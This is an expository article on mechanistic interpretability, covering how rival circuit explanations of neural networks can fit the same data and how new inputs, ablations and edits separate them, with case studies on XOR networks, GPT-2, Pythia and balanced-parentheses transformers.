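# Separating Rival Mechanistic Explanations of a Neural Network by Their Predictions on New Inputs and Interventions

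## Why several explanations can fit one network, and how a prediction can separate them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which parts of a trained neural network compute what, and in what steps, to produce its outputs. Training adjusts the numbers inside a network automatically, so nobody writes down the procedure the network follows. Researchers have to reconstruct it, and their reconstruction is called a mechanistic explanation. Sometimes two or more incompatible explanations of the same behaviour in the same network fit all the measurements to date. To choose between them, researchers have to test a new input or intervention for which the explanations predict different results.

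### The parts of a network and the tools for studying them

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations on that input. In the simplest kind of network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), each layer consists of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result.

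Most language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and combine two kinds of component. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each token's activations separately. Heads and MLP layers add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream, and later components take their input from that total. The last step converts the total into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction for the next token.

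Later components in a transformer can use the outputs of earlier ones, so a transformer is also a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still study, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads and about 32,500 edges by a common count. A circuit is a subset of these components and edges that researchers claim carries out a behaviour.

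A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a variable from a network's activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress this distinction in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, noting that models can encode linguistic properties that their task does not require.

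To find out what a network uses, researchers intervene on it. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero (zero ablation), to its average over many inputs (mean ablation), or to its value on another input (resampling), and the choice matters a good deal. Activation patching is more targeted. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one that lacks the decisive piece of information, then copies a single activation from one run into the other. If replacing a corrupted activation with the clean one restores the right answer, the clean activation probably carried the missing information.

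### How many explanations fit a very small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's standards of evidence pick out a single explanation. If more than one incompatible explanation meets those standards, the explanation is non-identifiable, a term from statistics. Two explanations are incompatible if they address the same behaviour in the same style but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

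Checking every possibility required a tiny network. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and perfectly computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR is a good choice because it can be built from simpler logic gates in many ways, such as "x or y, but not both" or "x without y, or y without x". Explaining how this network computes XOR therefore means identifying which gates it uses and which neurons compute them.

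Some researchers look for the circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues followed this strategy by testing every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that still computed XOR correctly. For each of these circuits, they searched for ways to label every neuron's activations as 0 or 1 so that the neuron behaved as a logic gate acting on the labels of the neurons feeding it. They found an average of 535.8 such interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

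Other researchers start from an algorithm and look for a part of the network that might implement it. They test this with an interchange, in which they replace the activations of some neurons with the ones those neurons have on a different input. They then check whether the output changes exactly as the algorithm implies it should when the matching intermediate value changes. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms on this network. Both got perfect scores, in a combined total of 159 different minimal placements.

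The count of 45,543 probably overstates the number of substantially different explanations. Many of them presumably differ by only a gate or a neuron, and Méloux and colleagues call most, but not all, of them incompatible. Even so, two different algorithms with perfect causal scores are enough to show that the score can't be used to choose between explanations.

The problem does not shrink as networks grow, at least over the range of sizes that could be searched. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of algorithm placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last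 few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one either.

Having several explanations for one network matters when they disagree on cases that people care about, and explanations that agree on the original test set often disagree beyond it. While the explanations agree on the cases that matter, people who can predict and control the network with one of them may not care that others would do as well. Méloux and colleagues take seriously the view that having several explanations isn't a problem. Physicists, for example, accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities and yield identical predictions.

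### A stricter test, and what still slips through

Causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, requires more of an explanation than the checks above. The explanation has to state which features of the input each part of the network responds to. The tester then swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap makes no difference. For example, if a part computes only whether a number is greater than 3, the tester should be able to replace its activation for an input of 5 with its activation for an input of 8. The explanation passes if the network's average error does not change after all the swaps.

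A blog post, *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, describes tests of the method on small hand-built programs, where the right answer is known. One program added four digits in a fixed order, and the testers scrubbed it under 24 hypotheses about that order. The true order gave an error of 0, compared with 68.2 for random labels, and the error was higher for hypotheses that got more of the additions wrong.

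However, it cannot separate hypotheses that describe the same function at the level of detail they specify. For example, the hypothesis "this part sorts a list" passes whether the part runs Quicksort or Mergesort. "The same function" here means only that the outputs match on the test inputs, so the two implementations may behave very differently on other inputs.

A worse failure comes from cancellation. Suppose the correct label is the XOR of two input bits, but a bad model returns the first bit, which is right half the time. A false hypothesis holds that the model returns the second bit. Scrubbing under that hypothesis keeps the second bit fixed and scrambles the first, so the model becomes right on some inputs where it was wrong and wrong on others where it was right. The average error stays at 0.5, and the false hypothesis passes. Checking each input separately would have caught the mistake.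 A commenter on the post noted that scrubbing derives an aggressive prediction from a hypothesis, and that false hypotheses can make true predictions. Passing a test therefore counts against a rival hypothesis only if the rival would have failed it.

### Do language models have one circuit per task?

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for multiple circuits in GPT-2. Their main test case was indirect object identification, where the model should, for example, rank "Mary" above "John" after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They used an optimiser to find a small circuit that does the task with every other edge set to zero, then ran it again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits, A with 1,158 edges and B with 1,289, chose the right name every time and shared only 96 edges. Across 20 circuits from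 the penalised search, only 11 edges appeared in every one.

The overlap between A and B is about double the roughly 46 edges that two random sets of those sizes would share, although Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. Their results also cast doubt on the idea that A and B are independent routes to the answer. Deleting all of A's edges from the full model lowers accuracy to 46%, roughly what guessing would give, even though 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges remain. The safer conclusion is that very different circuits can each do the task on their own, so finding one doesn't show that it is the only one.

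Circuits with different edges can still perform the same computation, however. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave a copying task to five open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. After a sequence like A B C D … A B C, the model should continue with D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands and a mixed control, and ran an automated circuit finder three times for each model and token set, which gave 75 circuits. In the largest model, two circuits typically shared under 40% of their edges, and circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. From the edges alone, the model appears to use separate machinery for rare and common tokens.

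If it were, the edges that turn up only for one band should help mainly on that band. When added to the edges common to all conditions, they helped on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band, depending on the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues also copied activations from inputs in one band into runs on another, and in the four larger models the output followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on a task that needs two separate rules, and there the circuits differed in function as well as in structure. They conclude that the circuit finder picks more or less arbitrarily among equivalent subgraphs.

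Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, disputes that this holds generally. Mahale ran GPT-2 small on the name task through 15,840 combinations of analysis settings that a competent analyst could defend, varying the discovery method, ablation type, evaluation metric and more. Of these, 7,561 yielded a usable circuit. Fixed code then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Two combinations chosen at random gave different statements 73% of the time. Of the two most common statements, one credited the behaviour to the early layers and the other to the late layers. Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, and comparing only circuits of equal size cut the figure to 27%.

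Mahale also checked whether the circuits get the same sentences right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of examples, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was only 0.015, so the circuits are not interchangeable by that measure.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and varied the inputs, and in the four larger models every circuit recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale varied the method, and a third of the circuits had only ten edges. The weakest circuits were about 51% accurate, and circuits that barely do a task are unlikely to do it the same way. Low accuracy can't fully explain the low agreement between circuits, though, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even at circuit sizes where accuracy reached 95%.

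The measures also differ in what they can show. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits in the larger models agree on 78% to 93% of examples. Their circuits were right about 88% to 96% of the time on average, and two circuits with those accuracies and unrelated errors would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples. The raw agreement is therefore weak evidence, and their case depends on the transfer and copying experiments, which are much stronger. Computing kappa for the 75 Pythia circuits and running the transfer experiments on Mahale's would do much to resolve this. Mahale's result so far covers one model and one task, and a replication on a Pythia model is planned.

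How stable circuits look also depends on the size of their components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits built from three sizes of component in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model. Circuits of learned features (patterns of activation that a separate network extracts) were more consistent across examples than circuits of single neurons on five of six tasks, but far less consistent than circuits of whole attention heads and MLP blocks.

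### Predictions on which rivals disagree

A discriminating prediction is a statement about an untried input or intervention for which rival explanations imply different results. A hypothetical network that adds four numbers between 0 and 9 can illustrate the different kinds. Under explanation A, the network adds the first and second numbers, adds the third and fourth, and then sums the two subtotals. Under explanation B, it pairs the first number with the third and the second with the fourth. Both methods give the same total, so ordinary inputs can't show which one the network uses. Suppose proponents of both explanations have located the component, P, that holds the subtotal containing the first number, and agree that no subtotal can exceed 18, the largest value required in training.

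- A shifted input differs in some specified way from the inputs used in training or in forming the explanation. Here the numbers could run up to 20. If A is right, errors appear when the first two numbers, or the last two, add up to more than 18. If B is right, they follow the other pairing.
- An untested ablation removes a part that nobody has yet removed. With the input 3, 5, 1, 2 and P at zero, A implies the answer 3 and B implies 7.
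- A researcher can design an edit from a hypothesis to produce a particular new output. Someone who believes A and wants the answer 12 on that same input would write 9 into P. If B is true, the network returns 16.
- An adversarial input is one that someone builds to make the network fail. A believer in A would choose 17, 17, 0, 0 and announce that the network will answer 18. If B is true, it will answer 34, correctly.

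The shifted input is the easiest of these tests to run, since it requires no access to the network's internals once the predictions have been made. In some disputes, such as the one over balanced parentheses, researchers do use internal measurements to make the predictions. The edit and the adversarial input are stricter tests than the ablation because they require predicting the exact wrong answer the network will give, which few wrong explanations can do. Many wrong explanations can correctly predict that an ablation will break the network, because networks are easy to break.

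The same logic has worked on brains. Hu and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment on mice preparing a movement. While the mice wait, neural activity in a motor area of both hemispheres predicts the coming movement. That activity might depend on loops within one hemisphere, the two hemispheres might hold redundant copies, or each might depend on the other. Recordings alone are consistent with all three explanations. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. So either hemisphere can hold the plan, and an undisturbed hemisphere can restore the other, which combines parts of more than one of the original explanations.

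### Why a new result counts for more than an old one

A known result cannot separate explanations that were all built to fit it. For example, all 45,543 interpretations of the XOR network match its behaviour on the four possible inputs, so checking those inputs again would not favour any of them.

Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must make testable predictions that could turn out false. Imre Lakatos gave a theory more credit for predicting novel facts than for explaining known ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply both ideas to interpretability in *Evaluating Explanations*. They define an explanation's accuracy as the probability it gives to the data researchers fitted it to, and its fruitfulness as the probability it gives to data they could not see at the time. Machine-learning researchers make the same distinction between training and test sets. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say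 that a good explanation should be hard to vary. If its supporters can accommodate any contrary result by adding a clause, the resulting fit is very little evidence for the explanation.

A result shifts the odds between A and B according to how probable it is under each explanation, regardless of when it was obtained. An old measurement that nobody used in building either explanation can therefore shift the odds just as effectively as a new one. New results are safer because nobody can have adjusted an explanation to fit them, knowingly or not.

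### When a prediction fails, something else may be to blame

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued early in the twentieth century that no experiment tests a hypothesis in isolation, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument to knowledge in general. A prediction follows from the hypothesis together with auxiliary assumptions, such as those about the instruments and conditions. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the failure does not show which.

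This is a practical problem for interpretability because ablating part of a network often changes how the rest behaves, although ablation studies usually assume that it removes only the intended information and leaves the rest working as before. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers ablate attention heads, later components partly compensate, by amounts that vary from input to input. The opposite problem occurs in zebra finches. Briefly silencing one song region disrupts singing at once, but permanently damaging it causes only a temporary deficit, because the sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits.

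A small study, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), gives a clear example in a language model. Yavuz asked a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model to pick the right capital city from two options, and selected the 12 neurons whose removal seemed to hurt its performance most. Setting them to zero cut the margin between the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect on the margin. Zeroing the selected neurons also reduced the margin on rephrased questions and on ten new ones. One explanation is that these neurons help to store or retrieve capitals.

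Then Yavuz replaced the same 12 activations with their values from other capital questions, and almost nothing changed. The activations were nearly the same on every question, with a typical deviation of 0.12 around a typical size of 2.53. The answer depends on that roughly constant signal, which zero ablation removes, but there was no sign that the neurons carry anything about Paris in particular. A researcher who predicted that removing the knowledge would hurt the answer could thus use the same neurons to confirm or refute the prediction, depending on the ablation.

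In a second experiment, on two-step questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, patching 12 neurons pushed the model from the final answer (Scar) to the intermediate one (Simba). This time, swapping in values from other questions did disrupt the answer, so these neurons carried something more specific. But in 17 of the 28 cases where patching the full group reversed the model's preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it alone. This is a pilot study with 20 questions and small models, useful mainly for showing that an interpretation can pass a random-neuron control and still be wrong.

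Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that their result depended on the ablation method. Band-specific edges had a slight advantage on their own band, which was statistically significant under resampling but not under mean ablation, and almost disappeared under zero ablation.

Researchers can still test an explanation, because they can also test the auxiliary assumptions. They can try several versions of an ablation, or run a negative control, which is the same test in a setting where the explanation is known to be false. An invented numerical example illustrates how much these checks help.

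Suppose explanations A and B start out equally likely. If A is true, a certain ablation makes the network fail at its task with probability 0.9; if B is true, with probability 0.2. The researcher runs it and the network fails. By Bayes' rule the probability of A is now

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82.

Now suppose the ablation is crude and breaks the network 30% of the time, whichever explanation is true. The chance of failure becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93 under A and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 under B. The same observation then raises the probability of A to only 0.93 / (0.93 + 0.44) ≈ 0.68.

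If a control experiment shows that stray breakage happens 5% of the time, the figure rises back to 0.79. If a second, different intervention also made the network fail, the figure would rise from 0.68 to 0.82, provided that the same probabilities apply and that stray breakage in the two interventions is unrelated. Repeating the first ablation would not help in the same way if the same stray breakage would happen again.

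If the network had kept working after the ablation, B would have risen to 0.89, whether the ablation was crude or clean. This is because stray damage from a crude ablation can break the network but can never keep it working. So when an intervention is rough, a result in which the network keeps working is more trustworthy than one in which it fails.

### Five verdicts

Because failed predictions leave this room for argument, a dispute over a mechanism can end in several ways.

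- Settled: researchers gave up one of the rivals because of the test.
- Narrowed: the test decided part of the question and left the rest open.
- Combined: a later account keeps parts of both rivals, as happened with the mouse experiment.
- Mixed: the network uses both mechanisms, side by side or on different inputs.
- Reopened: someone has disputed the test itself, usually by attacking an auxiliary assumption.

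"Combined" and "mixed" verdicts are easy to confuse. A combined verdict means that a third explanation has replaced the original two, neither of which was right as stated. In a mixed verdict, both explanations were right about different parts of what the network does, and the mistake was assuming that only one could be right.

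## Balanced parentheses: counting or nesting

A string of parentheses is balanced when all its parentheses can be paired off, each opening one with a later closing one, as in `(()())`. Researchers often train small transformers to tell balanced strings from unbalanced ones, because correct methods are known and test strings are easy to generate in any number. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, the post that introduced the method of that name, used such a classifier as one of its two demonstrations.

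In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 networks on strings of parentheses that the counting and nesting rules classify identically. What they observed inside a network on such strings often let them predict which rule it would follow on strings where the two disagree. They also concluded, more contentiously, that an internal pattern can predict a network's behaviour without helping to cause it.

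### Two rules that fit the same data

For a string of n parentheses, let o(j) be the number of opening parentheses among the first j symbols and c(j) the number of closing ones.

- Under the counting rule, a string is acceptable if o(n) = c(n).
- Under the nesting rule, it is acceptable if o(n) = c(n) and also o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n.

The nesting rule is the correct test for balance. It adds the requirement that closing parentheses never get ahead of opening ones, so the rules disagree only about strings with equal numbers in a bad order. The shortest example is `)(`, but `))((` shows the pattern better:

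| Position j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ) | ) | ( | ( |
| o(j) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| c(j) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| o(j) − c(j) | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

A network that counts parentheses accepts the string because it has as many opening as closing ones, but a network that checks nesting rejects it because closing parentheses outnumber opening ones at each of the first three positions.

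Li and colleagues trained networks on 200,000 strings, half of which satisfied both rules and half neither. They then tested the networks on 1,000 new strings of up to 40 symbols that satisfy only the counting rule. A network's score is the share of these strings it rejects, so a network that follows the nesting rule scores 100% and one that follows the counting rule scores 0%.

The networks had one, two or three layers, with two or four attention heads in each. Li and colleagues also varied weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, and trained each of the 18 combinations 15 times with different starting weights and data orders. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, so ordinary testing could not distinguish them.

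### Three clusters instead of two

On the new strings, the networks' answers formed the two expected clusters and a third, unexpected one. Sixty-six networks accepted every string, as the counting rule requires. Another 28 rejected at least 90% of the strings, though only three rejected them all. A further 18 gave nearly identical answers that fit neither rule. They accepted strings that began with `(` and rejected those that began with `)`, so they scored about 55%, the share of test strings that begin with `)`.

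These 18 networks can't be using the first-symbol rule on familiar strings, because it would wrongly accept about half of the unbalanced ones and the networks are at least 99% accurate. Li and colleagues suspect that a circuit useful early in training remains in the network, which later learned to override it on familiar data but not elsewhere. Two observations support this. All 18 are one-layer networks trained without weight decay, which tends to remove unused circuits, and many other one-layer networks seem to go through a first-symbol phase during training before they learn to count.

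A test meant to separate two explanations can thus show that both are wrong. The researchers might have interpreted 55% as an even mixture of counting and nesting if they had looked only at average scores.

Depth strongly affected which rule a network learned. None of the one-layer networks learned the nesting rule, two-layer networks tended towards it, and three-layer networks varied widely. Li and colleagues' claim that the clusters show rule-following to be all or nothing seems too strong, because by their own measure only 53% of the networks settled on a stable score of at most 20% or at least 80%. Some of the rest follow the first-symbol rule, but many of the deeper networks fall somewhere in between.

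### Reading the rule from attention

An attention head assigns each earlier position a weight, which determines how much information the head takes from that position. These networks produce their output at an end marker after the last parenthesis, so Li and colleagues examined the weight each head assigns to each parenthesis at that marker.

They call position j a violation if o(j) < c(j). The first three positions of `))((` are violations. A head tracks violations on a string if it gives every violation more attention than every other position, or if it gives every violation less. They call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both violations and other positions. Nearly all hierarchical heads belong to one of two types.

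- A violation-detecting head always gives more attention to violations. On `))((` it attends to the first three symbols.
- A sign-matching head attends to violations if the last symbol of the string is a violation, and to the other positions if it isn't. On `))((` it attends to the fourth symbol.

Every string in the new test set has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so the last symbol is never a violation and a sign-matching head should always attend to the non-violations. Among networks with a hierarchical head, 81% had only sign-matching heads, 9% had only violation-detecting heads and 8% had both.

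The researchers guessed that a network with a hierarchical head would judge strings by nesting rather than counting. Of the two- and three-layer networks that had such a head on familiar strings, 96% rejected more than half of the new strings. The absence of a hierarchical head was a much weaker predictor, since about a third of the networks that rejected more than half of the new strings did not have one.

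Some of this success comes from how the networks were trained. One-layer networks never have hierarchical heads and never nest, so depth alone predicts those cases. Li and colleagues checked this with the AUROC, the probability that the predictor scores a randomly chosen nesting network higher than a randomly chosen non-nesting one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On randomly held-out networks, the hierarchical-head rule reached 0.85, but a predictor using only depth, width and weight decay reached 0.95.

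When all the networks with a particular depth and weight decay were held out, the training settings gave an AUROC of 0.54, while the head rule, which uses internal evidence, still gave 0.73. This test is the fairest measure of what the heads add, and its result is much less impressive than the 96%.

Li and colleagues also trained a predictor on generic measurements, such as the largest attention weight and the average position a head attends to. None of these measurements refers to violations, yet the predictor did slightly better than the head rule, at 0.88 on random networks and 0.75 on unfamiliar settings. So attention contains useful information about the rule, but the hierarchical reading is only one way to extract it. That reading has the advantage of starting from a hypothesis about nesting, whereas the generic predictor had to be trained on other networks whose answers to the new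 strings were already known.

### Removing the heads that predict nesting

If hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, disabling them should make a network less likely to follow it. Li and colleagues made every head in a network spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions. As predicted, networks with violation-detecting heads became worse at rejecting the new strings, but networks with sign-matching heads became better at it. Doing this to one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions, as did replacing a head's attention with its average pattern.

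Sign-matching heads therefore correlate with nesting across the population of networks, but appear to hinder it within a single network. They are unlikely to be leftovers from training, because they were more common in networks trained with weight decay. Li and colleagues suggest they are either a side effect of learning to nest or a component that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings.

Flattening all the heads lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and a network's change in accuracy on these strings correlated at just 0.24 with its change on new ones. Anyone who had run the ablation only on familiar strings would have concluded that attention patterns hardly matter. Perhaps the networks contain backup circuits that compensate for the loss on ordinary inputs but not on unusual ones.

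The reversal is less damaging to causal thinking than it first appears, because it depends on how the heads are sorted. Li and colleagues make their predictions from heads that look hierarchical on familiar strings. The improvement after ablation appears when they sort heads by behaviour on the new strings. When they sort heads by behaviour on familiar strings, ablation tends to lower the nesting score for both types. One reason may be that a quarter of the heads that are sign-matching on familiar strings switch to favouring violations on the new ones. So the heads used to make the predictions do seem, on the whole, to support nesting. The heads that suppress it can be identified only by running the model on the new strings, so they can't be used to predict its behaviour on those strings in advance.

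Asiaee (2026) warns about this kind of sensitivity more generally in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*. Researchers usually summarise an ablation or patching experiment with a single number, and it is hard to tell whether that number reflects a stable causal effect or their evaluation choices.

The test set is also limited because the correct answer to every new string is "no", so anything that makes a network reject more of them raises its score. This is unavoidable, since no string can pass the nesting rule and fail the counting rule. The small drop on familiar data shows that flattened networks still accept ordinary balanced strings. But the score can't show whether a flattened network that rejects `))((` does so because it checks the order better, or because it now treats the string as unusual and unusual strings in training were usually unbalanced.

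### The same question in English

Li and colleagues repeated the study with a linguistics task from a 2020 paper by McCoy, Frank and Linzen, *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?* The network turns a statement into a yes-or-no question. For example, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?"

A network could learn to form questions by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules fit the training sentences, because the main auxiliary always comes first in them. The rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", and moving the main one gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

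The 79 networks were larger, with six layers and about 19 million parameters, and differed essentially only in their random seeds. All handled familiar sentences perfectly, and again they split into two clusters on the new ones. This time the indicator was a head in the first three layers that puts more than 0.2 of its attention on the main auxiliary just before the question begins, for at least 80% of familiar sentences. Fifty-nine networks had such a head.

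The published precision of 0.76 and recall of 0.85 imply that about 45 of those 59 networks favoured the main-clause rule, compared with 8 of the 20 without the head. Since two-thirds of all the networks favoured that rule, finding the head in a network raises the probability that it favours the rule only from 67% to 76%. The AUROC was also 0.76.

Ablating these heads changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average with either ablation method, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. The reversal found with parentheses did not recur, and Li and colleagues now describe it as proof that such a reversal can happen rather than as a general result.

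This less dramatic outcome arguably supports their main claim better, because the same heads, identified on familiar data, predict the rule but have no measurable effect on it. However, Li and colleagues also argue from the parenthesis results that a negative ablation result is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism, since backup circuits may take over. If so, their null result can't rule out that these heads normally help choose the auxiliary.

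### When a good approximation stops matching

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found before Li and colleagues did that parenthesis networks look simpler on familiar data than they are. Their paper, *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, examined the common practice of simplifying a network before interpreting it. They trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The networks had to predict closing brackets, which requires finding the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

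The networks seemed to do this in two steps. The first layer computes how deeply each position is nested, and the second uses that depth to find the matching opening bracket. An attention head chooses where to attend by comparing a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier one. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer by keeping only the directions along which these vectors vary most. With as few as four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket structures seen in training. On unseen structures, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it.

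The discarded dimensions apparently carried fine distinctions between depths. The remaining ones carried coarser information, such as whether a depth is odd or even, which is usually enough for easy strings. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows the effect in an even simpler network. With its representations cut to two components, the network still identified an easy feature perfectly, but it was at chance on a hard feature until at least four were kept.

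Friedman and colleagues also tried a simplification with the opposite fault, in which they forced the second layer to put all its attention on the single highest-scoring position. The simplified network matched the original on familiar and new structures. On strings nested deeper than any in training, where the original was about 75% accurate, the simplified network did slightly better. Someone relying on it would therefore have overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting.

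Similar gaps appeared in four-layer networks that complete computer code. The networks were trained on Java, and simplifying their heads changed more predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. The effect was largest for closing brackets and for words that had appeared earlier in the code. When one head that seems to copy such words was simplified, the network agreed with the original on 75% of repeated words in Java and as few as 61% in another language. Java code with deeper nesting produced no visible gap, perhaps because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next.

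These results undermine any explanation checked only on familiar data, whether by intervention or by observation. Li and colleagues avoid part of the problem by studying the full network rather than a simplified substitute. They predict its behavior from one feature of its attention and compare the prediction with what the network does.

### Causal features as predictors

Another way to predict a model's behaviour is to identify which internal features it uses and check whether it still uses them on a new input. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried this on five tasks with Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. In one task, the model must judge whether an item's price falls between two bounds. Earlier work had found that it compares the price with each bound and combines the results.

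Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, uses the kind of interchange applied to the XOR network to predict whether the model's answer to a new prompt is right. The researchers copy the activations that hold an intermediate result, such as the outcome of one comparison, from the new prompt into runs on prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. If the answers in those runs change as the algorithm implies, the researchers predict a correct answer to the new prompt. If not, they predict an error, because the model has probably reached its answer some other way.

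Counterfactual simulation was the best predictor of whether the model answered correctly in eight of ten cases where the prompts were changed in ways that should not affect the correct procedure, for example by introducing typos or a different currency. In the task of choosing the right name in a sentence, changing the language of the names cut the model's accuracy from 98% to 83%. Counterfactual simulation then separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.997. The AUROC was 0.767 for the model's own confidence and 0.607 for a probe on the last token of the prompt, which had reached 0.822 on familiar prompts.

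This is good evidence that features a model uses are more robust predictors than features it merely contains, but it doesn't show that a predictor has to be causal. On a fact-retrieval task with new worked examples in the prompt, a probe on activations outside the identified mechanism scored 0.837, below the 0.931 for counterfactual simulation but well above the 0.739 for the model's confidence. A strong causal effect also isn't enough to make a feature a good predictor. Huang and colleagues found early-layer features that strongly control the answer but hardly predict whether it will be correct, probably because the model computes them properly whether or not it makes a mistake later.

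The two studies also predict different things. Huang and colleagues predict which inputs one model with a known algorithm will get wrong, while Li and colleagues study many networks whose algorithms are unknown and predict which rule each has learned. A feature that helps with one prediction could be useless for the other.

In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (2026), Bugaud proposes that a mechanistic claim should pass a predictive and a causal test, using a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate. Researchers first derive a prediction from the mechanism and fix their criteria before generating the test data. They then intervene on the mechanism, with controls. Finally, they check that the claim still holds under different conditions without adjusting any settings.

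Bugaud applied this to the claim that the input doesn't affect certain dimensions of an Elman network's hidden state. Elman networks are an early design that reads one symbol at a time and updates the hidden state after each. Blind predictions on 300 newly trained networks had an AUROC of 0.97. At a threshold fixed in advance, 97.8% of the positive predictions were correct, and they included 92.0% of the true cases. Altering the weights behind the proposed mechanism broke the mechanism in all 393 attempts. The claim then held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

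Bugaud considered 15 hypotheses, and 13 failed the criteria set in advance. Plausible mechanisms are evidently easy to think of, and some of the 13 might well have survived without such criteria.

The surviving mechanism in Bugaud's study met both standards, so the result doesn't favour either. The study may also have been an unusually favourable case. Bugaud's related paper, *Which Regular Languages Admit Provably Correct RNN Implementations?*, proves that one kind of guarantee that an Elman network will handle longer strings is available only for languages in which some accepted string stays accepted whatever follows it. The language of balanced parentheses has no such string, since adding a symbol to a balanced string always unbalances it.

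### The case for requiring causes

Li and colleagues call their position instrumentalist, meaning they judge a scientific concept by its predictions and don't insist that it corresponds to a real part of the mechanism. They point to genetics, where a correlation between a visible trait and a drug response can be useful before anyone knows what links them.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out the opposing view. They sort claims into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Applied to parentheses, the levels are:

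- Association: do networks with a hierarchical head tend to nest?
- Intervention: does flattening the head's attention change how many strings the network rejects?
- Counterfactual: would this network have accepted this particular string if the head had attended elsewhere?

Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at a higher one. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed. However, they inferred the strength of a claim partly from verbs such as "encodes", which authors may use loosely.

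They accept that associations can predict, but object that one can't tell from an association when it will stop predicting. If some feature of training produces both sign-matching heads and the nesting rule, the heads will be a reliable sign of nesting as long as networks are trained that way. If the training changes, the link may weaken or vanish without warning. A causal account would identify the assumption behind the forecast, so that it could be checked before anyone relied on the forecast.

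In the parenthesis experiment, the head rule's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.73 when the networks came from an unfamiliar training setting. That was still above chance, but the researchers could not have predicted the size of the drop from the correlation alone. The held-out settings were also similar to the ones they kept, with the same task, the same architecture and similar sizes.

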